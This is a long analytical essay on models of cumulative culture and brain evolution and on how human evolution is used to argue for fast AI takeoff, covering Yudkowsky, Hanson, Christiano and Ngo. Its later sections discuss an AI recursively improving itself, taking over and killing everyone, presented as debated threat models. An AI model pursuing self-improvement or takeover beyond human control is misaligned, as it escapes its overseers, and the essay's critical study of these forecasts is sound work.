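Transmission fidelity is the chance that a learner copies a skill correctly. Suppose that each person who has a skill passes it to one learner, who succeeds with probability p, and that the skill dies out at the first failure. The expected number of people who ever have it, counting the inventor, is:

1 + p + p² + p³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − p)

With p at 0.90, the skill lasts for 10 people on average. A small gain in accuracy, to 0.95, halves the rate of failure and so doubles this to 20 people. At 0.99 the skill lasts for 100 people, or about 2,500 years if each is a generation younger than the last.

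Longer-lived skills give people more time to build on them, which can make the effect much larger. Suppose that a group invents one skill from scratch in each generation, keeps a share p of the skills it already has, and derives seven new skills from every hundred of them:

skills in the next generation = (p + 0.07) × skills now + 1

With p at 0.90, the group loses skills faster than it can build on them, and its repertoire levels off at about 33 skills. With p at 0.92, it levels off at 100. Above 0.93 it never levels off, and with p at 0.95 the group has more than 2,500 skills after 200 generations. Someone comparing the groups at 0.90 and 0.95 might well conclude that the second group's members were far more intelligent, although the groups differ only by a few percentage points in how accurately they copy.

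The gain is abrupt only in that a slight improvement in copying changes the group's long-run outcome, which still takes a long time to reach. With p at 0.95, the group's repertoire eventually doubles about every 35 generations, or nearly 900 years. A threshold like this is therefore compatible with a long period of slow growth.

Real skills also combine, and some are more useful than others. *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture* (Lewis and Laland, 2012) simulates a group that starts with two of ten simple skills. At each of 5,000 steps, the group invents another of the ten, combines two skills, modifies one or loses one. It tends to lose less useful skills first. A higher rate of loss represents poorer copying.

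When losses made up more than half of the steps, the groups sometimes had no culture. At exactly half, a little accumulated, and when losses fell to 40 per cent, the number, complexity and usefulness of skills rose sharply. The loss rate on its own explained 75 per cent of the variation in an overall measure of cumulative culture. The rate of combination explained 30 per cent, and the rate of invention from scratch had no significant effect. Growth could level off even with fairly low losses when groups relied heavily on invention from scratch, but it could accelerate with more combination and modification.

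The threshold at one half is partly arithmetic, because a group that loses skills more often than it gains them cannot accumulate any. Lewis and Laland also ran a version in which the four rates varied independently. Loss still mattered most, but modification then mattered more than combination. Neither version lets anyone invent a complex skill from scratch, so the model cannot show how much difference a genius would make. No one has measured typical copying fidelity in different species, so the model shows only that humans could have crossed a threshold that chimpanzees have not reached.

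### The Tasmanian dispute

A population's technology may depend as much on how many people there are to learn from as on how well people copy each other. Henrich argued this in 2004 using the example of Tasmania, which rising seas had cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Aboriginal Tasmanians once made bone tools but stopped several thousand years ago, and their toolkit was one of the simplest on record when Europeans arrived. Their brains had presumably not changed, so if isolation explains the loss, people with the same mental abilities can have very different levels of technology.

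In Henrich's model, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most fall short, but a few do better by luck or insight, and the next generation copies the best of those. The more learners there are, the better the best of them is likely to be:

change in skill = β × (0.577 + ln N) − α

N is the number of learners, α is how far the typical copy falls short, β is how widely the copies vary, and ln is the natural logarithm. If α is seven times β, skill improves only in groups of more than about 600 learners. If the skill is slightly harder to copy, so that α is eight times β, the group must have more than about 1,700. A small, isolated population could therefore lose its most difficult skills while keeping the easy ones.

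The philosopher Krist Vaesen and colleagues objected in 2016 that models of this kind work only under implausible conditions and conflict with the archaeological and ethnographic evidence. Learners in the model can pick out the most skilled person in the whole population, but children in many foraging societies learn mainly from their parents, and a child who copies a parent gains nothing from a larger population. Tasmanians may also have given up bone tools because they no longer needed them. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues defended their approach in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016).

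Laboratory experiments give the general idea some support. According to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, chains of participants who pass on paper aeroplanes or baskets are more likely to improve them when they can teach or talk, and when groups are larger or partly connected. Participants can improve designs without understanding why they work, as long as they copy the successful ones. But these experiments provide little evidence about why one island lost its bone tools.

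Researchers also dispute how to measure culture. *Complexity and technological evolution* criticises a well-known count of outstanding contributions in eleven academic fields, which others have cited as evidence that human culture is cumulative. The count shows that contributions became more numerous, but not whether they became more complex.

The cultural explanation would still hold if Vaesen and colleagues were right about Tasmania, because the Inuit example shows that people depend on inherited knowledge whether or not population size determines how much they have.

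### How culture could enlarge brains

So far culture has been an alternative to better brains, but it may also have produced them. Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018), in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, propose that selection favoured brains for their ability to store and manage knowledge, whether their owners worked it out or copied it. They simulated 50 groups over 200,000 generations, or five to six million years. Individuals inherit a brain size and a tendency to learn either alone or from others. They cannot know more than their brains can hold, and a large brain is a burden unless it has something in it:

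chance of dying = (brain size² ÷ 10,000) × e^(−λ × knowledge ÷ brain size)

Here λ measures how much knowledge helps an individual survive. An individual with a brain of size 50 and no knowledge has a 25 per cent chance of dying before it can reproduce. If its brain is full of knowledge and λ is 1, the chance falls to about 9 per cent.

Copying is of little use at first because nobody knows much. Under some conditions brains begin to grow anyway, because larger brains help individuals learn alone. Once the group knows enough and copies accurately enough, selection favours copying, a longer childhood and better judgement about whom to copy. More knowledge then supports larger groups, which produce still more knowledge, and this makes even larger brains advantageous. Muthukrishna and colleagues find that this loop starts only under narrow conditions, and that less accurate copying would tend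 to make brains smaller again.

This hypothesis differs from the arms race between rivals, in which one individual's gain cancels another's, because a good way of processing food remains useful when everyone knows it. It also differs from González-Forero and Gardner's model, in which a clever partner reduces the need for a large brain, because here other people's knowledge makes a large brain more useful. The hypothesis can also explain why technology kept improving after brains stopped growing. Even when difficult births limit brain size, people can still divide knowledge among specialists and copy it more accurately through schooling.

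The simulation reproduces known correlations in primates, such as the one between brain size and group size. That is a useful check, but several other theories would predict some of the same correlations. The simulation represents knowledge as a single quantity, as González-Forero's models do with skill, so the larger brains might only remember more.

If the loop is so beneficial, there must be a reason other species have not entered it. Boyd and Richerson suggested that the mechanisms for accurate copying are a net burden until there is already a body of difficult skills to copy. The mechanisms may have first evolved for something else, such as predicting what rivals would do. *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (2020) likewise finds that accurate copying evolves only under strict conditions. One is that learning without copying others is burdensome. Stout and Hecht reply to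 Boyd and Richerson that the ability to predict rivals would have been useful to many species, so its rarity also needs explaining. They raise the same objection to theories that start from a lucky combination of traits favouring large brains.

### Minds and culture as joint causes

Stout and Hecht try to join the two explanations by looking at how people learn a craft. A novice knapper cannot simply copy an expert's swing, because no two bodies are alike and small differences in the swing ruin the stone. No one can put the necessary feel for force and angle into words, either. When practice time is short, knowledge of knapping decays quickly as it passes from person to person, even if people can teach one another aloud. So learners have to alternate between watching or listening and long practice by themselves, through which they partly rediscover what the expert knows. Each generation passes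 on a flexible skill, and reproducing it takes social motivation, an understanding of other people's goals, and individual problem-solving.

On Stout and Hecht's account, cumulative culture has several ingredients, which could have evolved at different times and to different degrees. They see no reason to assume that feedback between brains and culture, once started, would have kept going by itself. They expect it to have stopped and restarted as circumstances changed, which fits the uneven fossil record better than a single runaway process does. If they are right, it is less likely that one new ability started the whole process, although there could still have been thresholds along the way.

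It is also compatible with a large role for individual intelligence. *The elephant in the room* argues that the ability to reason about tools and materials enables people to keep acquiring and improving technical knowledge. Evidence from apes suggests that social and individual learning can evolve together. In *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016) found that Sumatran orangutans in zoos solved problems better than Bornean orangutans, which are more solitary in the wild, and they think that selection for learning from others also improved the ability to learn alone. However, the study compared only two species, and they differ in more than sociability.

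Culture depends on capable minds and also shapes them, so there may be no correct way to divide the human advantage between the two. Franklin's men had human brains without the local culture, and they died. Chimpanzees raised in human homes are surrounded by human culture and become better at learning from people, but they never learn algebra. Suppose that what a species can achieve is its individual ability multiplied by its accumulated knowledge, and that both start at 1. If ability doubles and knowledge triples, achievement rises from 1 to 6, a gain of 5. Better minds alone would have added 1 and more knowledge alone would have added 2, so the remaining 2 come from having both.

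That remainder makes the human case harder to use as evidence about AI. Advocates who credit the whole gain to better minds overstate what a change in the brain can do by itself. Critics who stress culture, such as Pope, still need to explain why only one lineage could accumulate so much of it. If the decisive change was the one that first let knowledge accumulate, it may have been what Yudkowsky calls a one-time gain, which a mind that already learns from others could not repeat.

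## How human evolution is used to argue for rapid AI progress

Human evolution is a good basis for predicting rapid AI progress only if something in it could happen again. In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky points to the returns on intelligence. If improvements to hominin brains kept producing good results, he reasons, an AI's improvements to itself should too, and much sooner.

He introduces the problem using the example of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. Neutrons split uranium atoms, which release more neutrons. The average number of new neutrons per neutron is called k. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew so slowly only because a small share of the neutrons emerged late. With the same k and no late neutrons, output would have doubled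 every tenth of a second. The speed of growth therefore depends on how soon each return arrives as well as on its size.

An AI that works on improving itself might have a k below 1. Computers as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann might then exist, but millions of them would achieve only slightly more than one. With a k just above 1, AI would gradually speed up the world economy. With a much higher k and quick returns, a single AI might become far more capable than everyone else. Yudkowsky expects something like this last outcome, and human evolution is one of his main reasons.

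### Growing brains and the Jevons paradox

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines became more efficient. Efficiency made steam power cheaper, and people found so many new uses for it that total coal consumption rose. The same can happen with lighting. More efficient bulbs will lower the electricity bill of a household whose rooms are already bright enough, but a household with dim rooms may use so much more light that its bill goes up.

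Yudkowsky infers from the growth of hominin brains that improvements in how brains worked made extra brain tissue more worthwhile. A body can use energy for its brain, its immune system or anything else, and selection tends towards a balance in which a little more energy would help reproduction about equally wherever it went. Suppose the brain uses 20 per cent of the body's energy, and a mutation lets it do the same work with 19 per cent. If more thinking would bring little benefit, brains should shrink and the saved energy should go elsewhere. Hominin brains grew instead. For that to happen, more tissue must have added ability, and more ability must still have helped hominins leave offspring.

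A simple calculation shows how much this rules out. Suppose the amount of thinking equals efficiency times energy, and selection stops adding energy when another unit would no longer bring a net benefit. The table shows what happens when efficiency doubles.

| Benefit of thinking | Energy the brain uses afterwards |
|---|---|
| Square root of the amount | Twice as much |
| Logarithm of the amount | The same |
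| Approaches a ceiling (1 − 1/amount) | About 29% less |

Returns diminish in every row of the table, but the brain still grows in the top row, where four times as much thinking brings only twice the benefit. Brain growth is therefore evidence against severely diminishing returns but not against milder ones, and Yudkowsky claims no more than this. He also thinks it plausible that the returns have levelled off recently, which would fit the slight shrinkage of human brains since the Old Stone Age.

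Brains could also have grown without any improvement in how they worked. Meat and cooking may have given hominins more energy to support larger brains. Shared knowledge could also have made a large brain more useful by giving it more to store, as Muthukrishna and colleagues propose. In either case, extra thinking would still have been worthwhile, but the growth would be weaker evidence that improving how a brain works makes further growth more worthwhile. That is the part of the argument that resembles an AI rewriting its own software.

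### Whether later improvements took longer

If each improvement to hominin minds had been much harder than the last, the later ones should have taken far longer. Yudkowsky sees no sign of this. In his example, *Australopithecus* took 3.2 million years to become *Homo erectus*, which took another 1.8 million to become *Homo sapiens*. He admits that these species are arbitrary milestones and that the comparison requires some measure of how much minds improved in each interval. For this he relies on brain sizes, tools, campfires and the anatomy of the throat, which he thinks show improvement at a steady or slightly increasing pace. Stone tools don't fit this pattern well, because the basic handaxe lasted for more than a million years.

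Years are also a poor measure of how hard evolution was working. Two scorpions may compete on armour, but two hominins were more likely to compete on brains, and probably increasingly so as their brains did more for them. Stronger selection could therefore have hidden diminishing returns. For the later interval to have used ten times as much selection as the earlier one, selection on brains would have to have been about 18 times as strong:

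10 × 3.2 million years ÷ 1.8 million years ≈ 18

Nobody has measured how strongly selection acted on hominin intelligence, so it is hard to rule out that selection became stronger. Yudkowsky agrees that it very probably did. He replies that so much selection should have achieved a great deal, which would put humans even further ahead of chimpanzees than they seem. He thinks it would be inconsistent to believe that selection on human brains was enormously strong, that each successive mutation added less, and that the result was still noticeable.

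Yudkowsky also argues that if intelligence became steadily harder to improve, slower species should have caught up with the leader. Millions of species are poisonous, for example, and none has far better poison than all the others. Only one species has human-level intelligence now. But 100,000 years ago, *Homo sapiens* shared the world with Neanderthals and several other hominins, the near-equals he would expect if intelligence did become harder to improve.

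### How a useful mutation spreads

Yudkowsky's reply about stronger selection depends on the mathematics of how mutations spread. A new mutation begins in one individual, and even a helpful one usually disappears. In a stable population, parents have two surviving children on average, and each child has an even chance of inheriting the mutation, so a parent passes an ordinary mutation to one child on average. For a mutation with a fitness advantage of s, the average is 1 + s, or 1.03 if s is 0.03. Even with that advantage, chance variation means that about 36 per cent of the time no child inherits the mutation.

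Once many individuals carry the mutation, a few unlucky families no longer matter and it will almost certainly spread to everyone. Geneticists call this fixation. Yudkowsky uses two standard approximations, which assume a small advantage and a large population that mates at random:

chance of fixation ≈ 2s

generations until fixation ≈ 2 × ln(N) ÷ s

N is the population size and ln is the natural logarithm. The number of copies grows by a factor of 1 + s per generation, so it takes about ln(N) ÷ s generations for one copy to become common. The old version of the gene then takes about as long to disappear, so the formula has a factor of 2.

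For an advantage of 3 per cent in a population of 100,000:

chance of fixation ≈ 2 × 0.03 = 6%

generations until fixation ≈ 2 × 11.51 ÷ 0.03 ≈ 768

About 94 in every 100 beneficial mutations of this kind never spread through the population, and one that does takes about 19,000 years, assuming 25-year generations. Population size makes little difference. Yudkowsky's example, with 500,000 individuals, gives 875 generations, or about 22,000 years. The size of the advantage matters much more. If it falls to 0.03 per cent in the population of 100,000, the chance of fixation drops to 0.06 per cent and the time rises to about 77,000 generations, more than a quarter of the generations since the split from chimpanzees.

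Yudkowsky concludes that brain mutations must have kept bringing substantial advantages, because otherwise evolution would have nearly stopped. This is a good argument against one form of diminishing returns, in which each useful mutation helps less than the last. But returns could also have diminished because useful mutations became rarer. If one mutation in a million once improved the brain and later only one in ten million did, the later improvements could have been as useful as the earlier ones.

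Selection can also increase brain size by acting on existing genetic variation. People differ in many genes that slightly affect brain size. If the variants for larger brains each become a little more common, the average brain can grow considerably without any of them spreading to everyone. Hominin brains probably grew largely this way, so the two formulas are a less reliable guide to how hard the growth was.

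The formulas have another use in Yudkowsky's argument. Some mutations help only when another is already common, so evolution has to acquire them in order. If each one had to wait for the last to reach fixation, fewer than 370 could have spread since the split from chimpanzees, even with a 3 per cent advantage each:

280,000 generations ÷ 768 ≈ 365

Independent mutations can spread at the same time, so the total could be far higher. But the limit helps explain why human brains look like enlarged chimpanzee brains rather than a new kind of organ, even if selection on them was intense.

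### Fitness gains and cognitive gains

A mutation's effect on reproduction also doesn't measure its effect on thinking, because a tiny improvement in ability can bring a large gain in fitness. If most people in a group want to marry the cleverest person available, someone only slightly cleverer than the rest may have far more choice of partners. Yudkowsky accepts that competition for mates could have had this effect. An AI working out how proteins fold gains no such advantage from being slightly better than another AI.

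Each new mutation could therefore have added less ability than the last while bringing the same reproductive advantage. Hominin brains would then have kept growing, but an AI that tried to improve itself would run into diminishing returns. Yudkowsky thinks only a "baroque" reading of the evidence finds diminishing returns in human evolution. That seems too dismissive, since rivalry is a standard explanation for why human brains grew, and González-Forero and Gardner's evidence against it does not cover competition for mates.

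### Natural selection and engineers

Human intelligence could be hard for engineers to produce even if it was fairly easy for evolution. Yudkowsky thinks that engineers should have less trouble, because natural selection is slow and has no foresight. He asks readers to imagine that every 2 per cent improvement in car engines since the Model T had only a 4 per cent chance of being adopted, and that adoption took a thousand generations. Carmakers can instead put a better engine in every new car within a few years. Engineers can also plan a design whose half-finished versions would be useless. Freely rotating wheels are very efficient, but evolution has produced them only a handful of times because the intermediate stages rarely help.

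The figure of 768 generations supports only part of this claim, because it measures how long selection takes to spread an improvement, not how long the improvement took to find. Software engineers can spread an improvement in almost no time, and finding improvements is most of what AI researchers do. Evolution searches slowly but on an enormous scale. A human baby has roughly 60 new mutations, so a population of 100,000 produces about six million in each generation. Over the 768 generations that one useful mutation takes to spread to everyone, more than four billion others arise.

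Foresight may also matter less in AI than in car design. Engineers choose a neural network's structure and training data, but gradient descent produces its abilities through small adjustments, without any plan. Gradient descent may still be much more efficient than natural selection, but Yudkowsky's comparison between selection and a designer who understands the whole machine does not show that it is.

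Yudkowsky also uses evolution to predict the relative difficulty of different stages of AI development. He would be astonished if engineers needed 80 years to build an AI as intelligent as *Homo erectus* and then another 90 to reach *Homo sapiens*, because evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce *Homo erectus* and less than two million to get from there to *Homo sapiens*. He compares chimpanzee intelligence to a cake and human intelligence to the icing, and argues that anyone who can bake that much cake should be able to add the icing.

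He admits that the stages might be unequally difficult for evolution but equally difficult for engineers, though he thinks this unlikely without a specific reason to expect it. One reason is that machines do not acquire abilities in the order that animals did. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, when no robot could get through a forest as well as a monkey. AI may never pass through a stage that resembles *Homo erectus*, and evolution's timetable would then be of little use for predicting its progress. Uneven abilities could also make progress faster. Yudkowsky notes that an AI with the general intelligence of *Homo erectus* might be unusually good at programming, and so improve itself sooner than its other abilities would suggest.

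### When the mind does the improving

Growing intelligence probably strengthened selection on hominin brains, but hominins could not use their intelligence to redesign their own brains. An AI that does AI research might be able to improve its own design. Yudkowsky therefore takes the relation he sees in human evolution between the effort that goes into improving a mind and the ability that results, and asks what would happen if the mind used that ability to improve itself.

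The answer depends heavily on that relation. In the middle column of this table, the same effort goes into improvement every year, as with steady selection. In the right-hand column, the yearly effort is proportional to the ability reached so far.

| Ability grows as | Constant effort | Effort proportional to ability |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of total effort | Progress slows | Progress still slows |
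| Square root of total effort | Progress slows | Progress is steady |
| Total effort | Progress is steady | Progress is exponential |
| Square of total effort | Progress accelerates | Ability becomes infinite in a finite time |

No real quantity becomes infinite, so the bottom row means only that growth would become extremely fast until something limited it. Yudkowsky thinks that hominin ability grew in proportion to total selection or somewhat faster, which would put a self-improving AI in one of the lower two rows or between them. If ability instead grew more like the square root of total selection, the AI would improve at a constant pace.

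Exponential growth can also be slow. Ability could double every 20 years or every 20 minutes, and fossils cannot show which to expect of AI. The doubling time depends on how much useful research an AI of a given ability can do in a day. To estimate that, Yudkowsky has to rely on facts about computers, such as how fast they run and how easily their owners can change the software.

He points out that frequent small gains can be worth more than rare large ones. An investment that grows by 0.1 per cent every hour, with the gains compounding, multiplies by more than 6,000 in a year, so it beats one that multiplies by 100 in a year. An AI that could keep improving its own code would likewise have little reason to wait for a new chip factory. He compares such an AI to a reactor without delayed neutrons. But the comparison with investments assumes that there will be another 0.1 per cent to gain every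 hour.

Yudkowsky expects that a mind improving itself without outside help will either get stuck or improve explosively. He thinks few minds would fall in between, and any that made slow but significant progress would soon speed up. But an AI too weak to improve itself unaided could still do a tenth of the work while people did the rest. Its share could then rise over several years, and progress would speed up before any AI could improve itself alone. Yudkowsky's two outcomes are therefore more plausible for an isolated machine than for a research industry.

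### Whether language was a one-time gain

Yudkowsky himself raises the objection that human success partly reflects the benefits of language, which can perhaps be gained only once. Humans accumulate knowledge, whereas chimpanzees hardly do. If most of the human advantage came from starting to accumulate knowledge, an even better brain would not bring another gain of the same size.

He replies that humans may have barely crossed it. A surgeon cannot copy her skill into a student's head, but an AI might pass on a complete skill exactly, or make thousands of copies of its best researcher. People might therefore have only 1 per cent of the possible ability to share knowledge, with most of the benefits still to come.

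But sharing that 1 per cent might account for most of the benefit. In Yudkowsky's example, a thousand people who share a little of what they know outperform a hundred million who share nothing. This doesn't show that a thousand who shared everything would outperform a hundred million who shared a little. He cites the printing press as evidence against this objection, because it improved an existing ability to share knowledge and came before the Industrial Revolution. The evidence is weak, since about three centuries separated the two in Europe, and China had printing much earlier without industrialising.

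Another possible one-time gain is generality. In Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, a mind that reaches the human level can understand anything that any mind can understand, so nobody gains by becoming more intelligent. Yudkowsky finds this much less convincing than the argument from language. Someone who could never grasp linear algebra could, with unlimited time and paper, simulate von Neumann's brain by hand and still not understand linear algebra. Being able to carry out every step of a calculation is therefore not enough for understanding, and there may be levels of understanding that humans have not reached.

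Yudkowsky adds that in a sense every gain happens only once. Nobody can invent the steam engine twice, yet people keep inventing other things. He doubts that a species as young as *Homo sapiens* has already crossed all the important thresholds. This is a reasonable reply to the view that human intelligence is the limit. It gives much less support to a prediction of abrupt progress, which also requires that the next threshold be within reach and that crossing it quickly make a large difference.

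### Hanson's alternative

Hanson thinks that growth usually comes from many small innovations that people share, not from one project that improves itself. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the blog posts in which he and Yudkowsky argued about this in 2008. Hanson imagines a company, UberTool, that makes tools for improving tools. Each better tool helps its staff improve the others. The company keeps its main inventions to itself until it is productive enough to take over most industries. He asks what would persuade an investor that this could work, and why the same story should be more believable about a small group of AIs.

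Hanson's example of a real attempt is the computer scientist Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to develop better computer tools and then led a team that did so. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. It had a clear plan and a large head start, but it did not become radically more productive, even at improving its own tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson does not think a few more brilliant ideas would have saved it. He argues that most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who make and use the tools.

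The number of separate insights affects how far one competitor can get ahead. Suppose two companies can each score up to 100 points for quality. If a single coin toss decides all 100 points for each company, one will beat the other by 100 half the time. If each company instead gets a hundred tosses worth one point each, the gap will usually be less than ten. Hanson says quality varies more when it depends on a few crucial choices than when it depends on many small ones. Competitors also stay closer together when they can copy one another or use the same standards.

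An important difference between evolution and industry is how easily competitors can copy each other. Chimpanzees could not copy a useful gene from early humans, whereas an AI company can read its rivals' papers or hire their staff. Hanson notes that the form of life now on Earth seems to have eliminated all trace of any others, while farming and industry produced much less extreme winners. He thinks the winners were less extreme mainly because knowledge had become easier to copy.

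Yudkowsky replied that farming set too low a standard for comparison. He put most weight on how quickly a competitor's output could be used to improve the competitor, which he called "recursivity", and on how much early success leads to more success. In his view, these two factors explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. A better mouse made Engelbart's staff more productive without improving their brains. Hanson was not sure he understood recursivity, and he did not see why early success should help AIs more than it helps teams of people with tools.

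Hanson's alternative could also be fast. According to Yudkowsky, Hanson predicted that the world economy would eventually double every one to twelve months. An economy that doubled every month would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. Their main disagreement is over whether this growth would be spread across the economy or happen inside one project.

The evidence about culture supports Hanson's account of the past few thousand years, when brains changed little and people built on one another's inventions. It is less useful for explaining what happened earlier, because people first needed brains that could use those inventions. Yudkowsky also distrusts forecasts that rest on a favourite comparison, such as Hanson's comparison of AI to farming and industry, or the inventor Ray Kurzweil's comparison of it to the steady improvement of computer chips. He prefers to reason from causes, but much of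 his evidence about how those causes work comes from human evolution, which is a single case.

### The argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) gives general readers a simpler argument from human evolution, using a parable in which gods compete to make their own species dominant. *The end is nigh*, a review in The Spectator, recounts how an obscure ape god claims two million years ago that he has already won, although it will take a few more moves. The reviewer finds the book's parables as shallow as a school play about road safety. This one also depends on hindsight, because the reader knows which species won, but nobody examining the apes of the time could have been so confident.

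*Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, in the book's online supplement, compares people with specialised animals. A peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles an hour and a sperm whale can dive miles below the sea, but neither could survive the other's dive. People have gone faster than the falcon and deeper than the whale in machines they designed. Their ancestors seldom had to build anything more complicated than a spear, so people cannot have inherited instincts for building aircraft or submarines. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that these achievements come from a general ability to learn about unfamiliar things.

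Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate generality with two people new to a town. Alice memorises the way to each shop, and Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on her usual routes, but Beth can find her way anywhere and could help to plan another town. Yudkowsky and Soares think some minds do more of this map-like learning than others. They admit that there is no mature theory of generality and that they have no formal way to measure it.

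Yudkowsky and Soares describe human ancestors as "selected to be good at solving problems, broadly construed", which would make humans a weaker example of narrow training that generalised. Their choice of examples also favours humans, because people tend to notice the problems that people can solve. But their argument only requires that humans can solve a wider range of problems than other animals, which is hard to deny.

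Breadth alone does not make progress sudden, so *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* adds an argument about thresholds. It returns to the example of a nuclear reactor, where a little more uranium can turn a reaction that would die out into a runaway one. It argues that something similar happened to hominins, whose brains improved gradually until a huge gap opened between them and other apes. *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?* adds that nobody could have found the threshold by examining brains, since human brains have no extra part for being very clever.

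Yudkowsky and Soares put more weight on size than Yudkowsky did in his 2013 report, where he attributed most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees to better algorithms. They describe the human brain as a larger and slightly upgraded version of the chimpanzee's, and suggest that AI might need to become only three or four times larger to cross a similar threshold. The history of AI makes size alone an unlikely explanation. Yudkowsky and Soares note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, had about 1.5 billion adjustable values, and they cite an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4, released four years later. That is about ten doublings, compared with two for the human brain since the split from chimpanzees. The models improved greatly, but the increase in size did not by itself produce anything like the gap between chimpanzees and people.

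*Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025) acknowledges much of this uncertainty. It says that closing the remaining gap might take only a little more scale, or one new algorithm, or four. It also accepts that language and science may not be thresholds for AI, because AI systems have had some knowledge of both from the start. A missing ability such as long-term memory might be the threshold instead. This makes the theory hard to test, since almost any deficit could turn out to be the threshold.

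Yudkowsky and Soares treat possible thresholds mainly as a reason to act early. They joke that hominins took millions of years to get halfway to the Moon and two days to go the rest of the way, so it would be foolish to wait until they were halfway there to act. The joke depends on measuring progress by distance travelled, which stayed at almost zero while people were acquiring everything they needed for the trip. Someone watching hominins would have had other warnings, including farming and writing thousands of years before the launch.

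They also say that their main conclusion, that superhuman AI would kill everyone, does not depend on a fast takeoff. In Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier objects that such details matter, because different accounts of how AI might take over call for different research and policies. She argues that the book's proposals for strict monitoring of computer chips follow from very specific beliefs about AI. A reviewer in Lawfare also considers the book's thesis unproven, partly because nobody knows what will happen before the first superhuman AI. People will have to prepare while systems still seem harmless if AI crosses a threshold without warning, but they will have time to study weaker systems and correct some of their mistakes if its abilities grow visibly for several years first.

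## Whether evolution was selecting for the abilities that made humans dominant

Yudkowsky uses thresholds to explain why humans and chimpanzees, whose brains are rather similar, had such different effects on the world. A simpler explanation is that selection on chimpanzees never favoured the things humans turned out to be good at. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues that this makes the human leap a poor guide to AI, because developers select for useful ability all along.

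The skills a chimpanzee needs have little to do with designing technology, doing science or accumulating culture. There is some overlap, or humans could never have evolved, but Christiano thinks it is small enough that simple changes might make a chimpanzee much better at all three. If so, a chimpanzee's weakness at science reflects how little selection favoured scientific ability, and is almost no evidence of how hard a scientific mind is to build.

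Suppose a school coaches its pupils in running for years but has no pool. Their running times improve slowly, and most of them can't swim a length. Then the school builds a pool and hires a swimming coach. Within a term most pupils can swim ten lengths, because they already have strong hearts and lungs. A graph of their swimming would show a leap after years of almost no progress, because the school changed what it taught. If it had coached swimming from the start, the graph would have risen gradually.

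Christiano adds that human intelligence is extremely good for groups, while selection acts mostly on individuals. Suppose a hominin gives up 5 units of food to teach a trick to its band of 50, and the trick brings the band 100 extra units, shared equally. The band gains 95 units overall, but the teacher gets only 2 back and ends up 3 worse off. Selection would tend to eliminate teaching, even though teaching lets a species build up technology.

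AI developers want useful systems and will continue to want them. A slightly worse version of a technology is usually easier to build than the best one, so someone will probably build it first. Christiano expects that AI slightly less capable than the most powerful systems would already transform the world. He accepts that selection pressure can shift from one skill to another within a single training run, as it did in evolution, but he says this doesn't happen to the AI field as a whole. According to the reference article *Changing selection pressures argument*, Ngo later gave the argument that name.

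The argument works only if selection changed at about the right time, and fossils give some evidence that it did. Hominin brains grew in phases and, by Gingerich's estimates, far more slowly than selection could have enlarged them, so selection for larger brains was probably weak most of the time. But nobody knows when selection began to favour culture in particular. A change in selection also can't directly explain the enormous technological advances of the last 11,000 years, since brains changed little in that time.

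### Steep ground and long walks

*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* replies that even if evolution wasn't selecting for intelligence, a sudden rise in it would show that small changes to a brain can produce large gains in intelligence, because each generation differs only slightly from the last. The post adds that developers who aim for intelligence should find such changes more often than evolution did, because their methods look for the direction of fastest improvement.

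But gradual improvement can also produce a large advantage if it continues long enough. Hominin brains took more than 100,000 generations to triple in size, which looks gradual, although ability may have risen less smoothly than size. A commenter on the post defends Christiano on similar grounds, arguing that selection began to favour intelligence late and then made fast but continuous progress, so evolution is weak evidence about AI either way.

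A second objection in *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* is harder to answer. Developers have no direct measure of intelligence, so they train and test AI on narrow tasks that stand in for it. Their systems may improve steadily at those tasks while changing abruptly in other ways.

### Ngo's two questions

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo tests Christiano's argument with two questions. He gives a 50 per cent chance that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30 per cent chance that developers will continually pursue every simple change that would make AI much more powerful. These figures are personal judgements, and he admits that the questions are very hard to make precise.

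He thinks chimpanzees have fairly good general skills, such as memory, and fairly good social skills, such as reading emotions, but lack the cultural skills of language, imitation and teaching. Anatomy can't be the whole reason they lack even a simple language, because parrots can form words and don't have one either. He considers three explanations, with credences he calls very rough.

| Why other animals lack advanced cultural skills | Ngo's credence | What it would suggest about AI |
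|---|---|---|
| The skills are of little use without near-human general and social skills | 40% | Usefulness could rise abruptly |
| Selection does not favour the skills directly | 45% | The human leap is a poor guide |
| The skills are too complex to acquire without near-human general and social skills | 15% | Some abilities could arrive quickly once others are in place |

The low-usefulness explanation fits Lewis and Laland's finding that culture builds up much faster once copying is accurate enough. Culture may also be more useful in larger groups. The complexity explanation draws on infants' ability to learn language, which may have required a lot of earlier selection for general ability.

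Christiano's argument fits best with the idea that selection did not favour cultural skills directly. It might not have done so because language is useless to a speaker without a listener, speakers may lie, and listeners may never return the favour. Ngo objects that animals have evolved other kinds of altruism despite such problems, probably by starting with relatives. In the example of the hominin teacher, a parent who gives up 5 units to teach one child something worth 12 gains 6 in return, because the child carries half of the parent's genes. Ngo still considers this explanation the most likely, partly because he can imagine breeders producing chimpanzees with useful cultural skills within a few thousand years.

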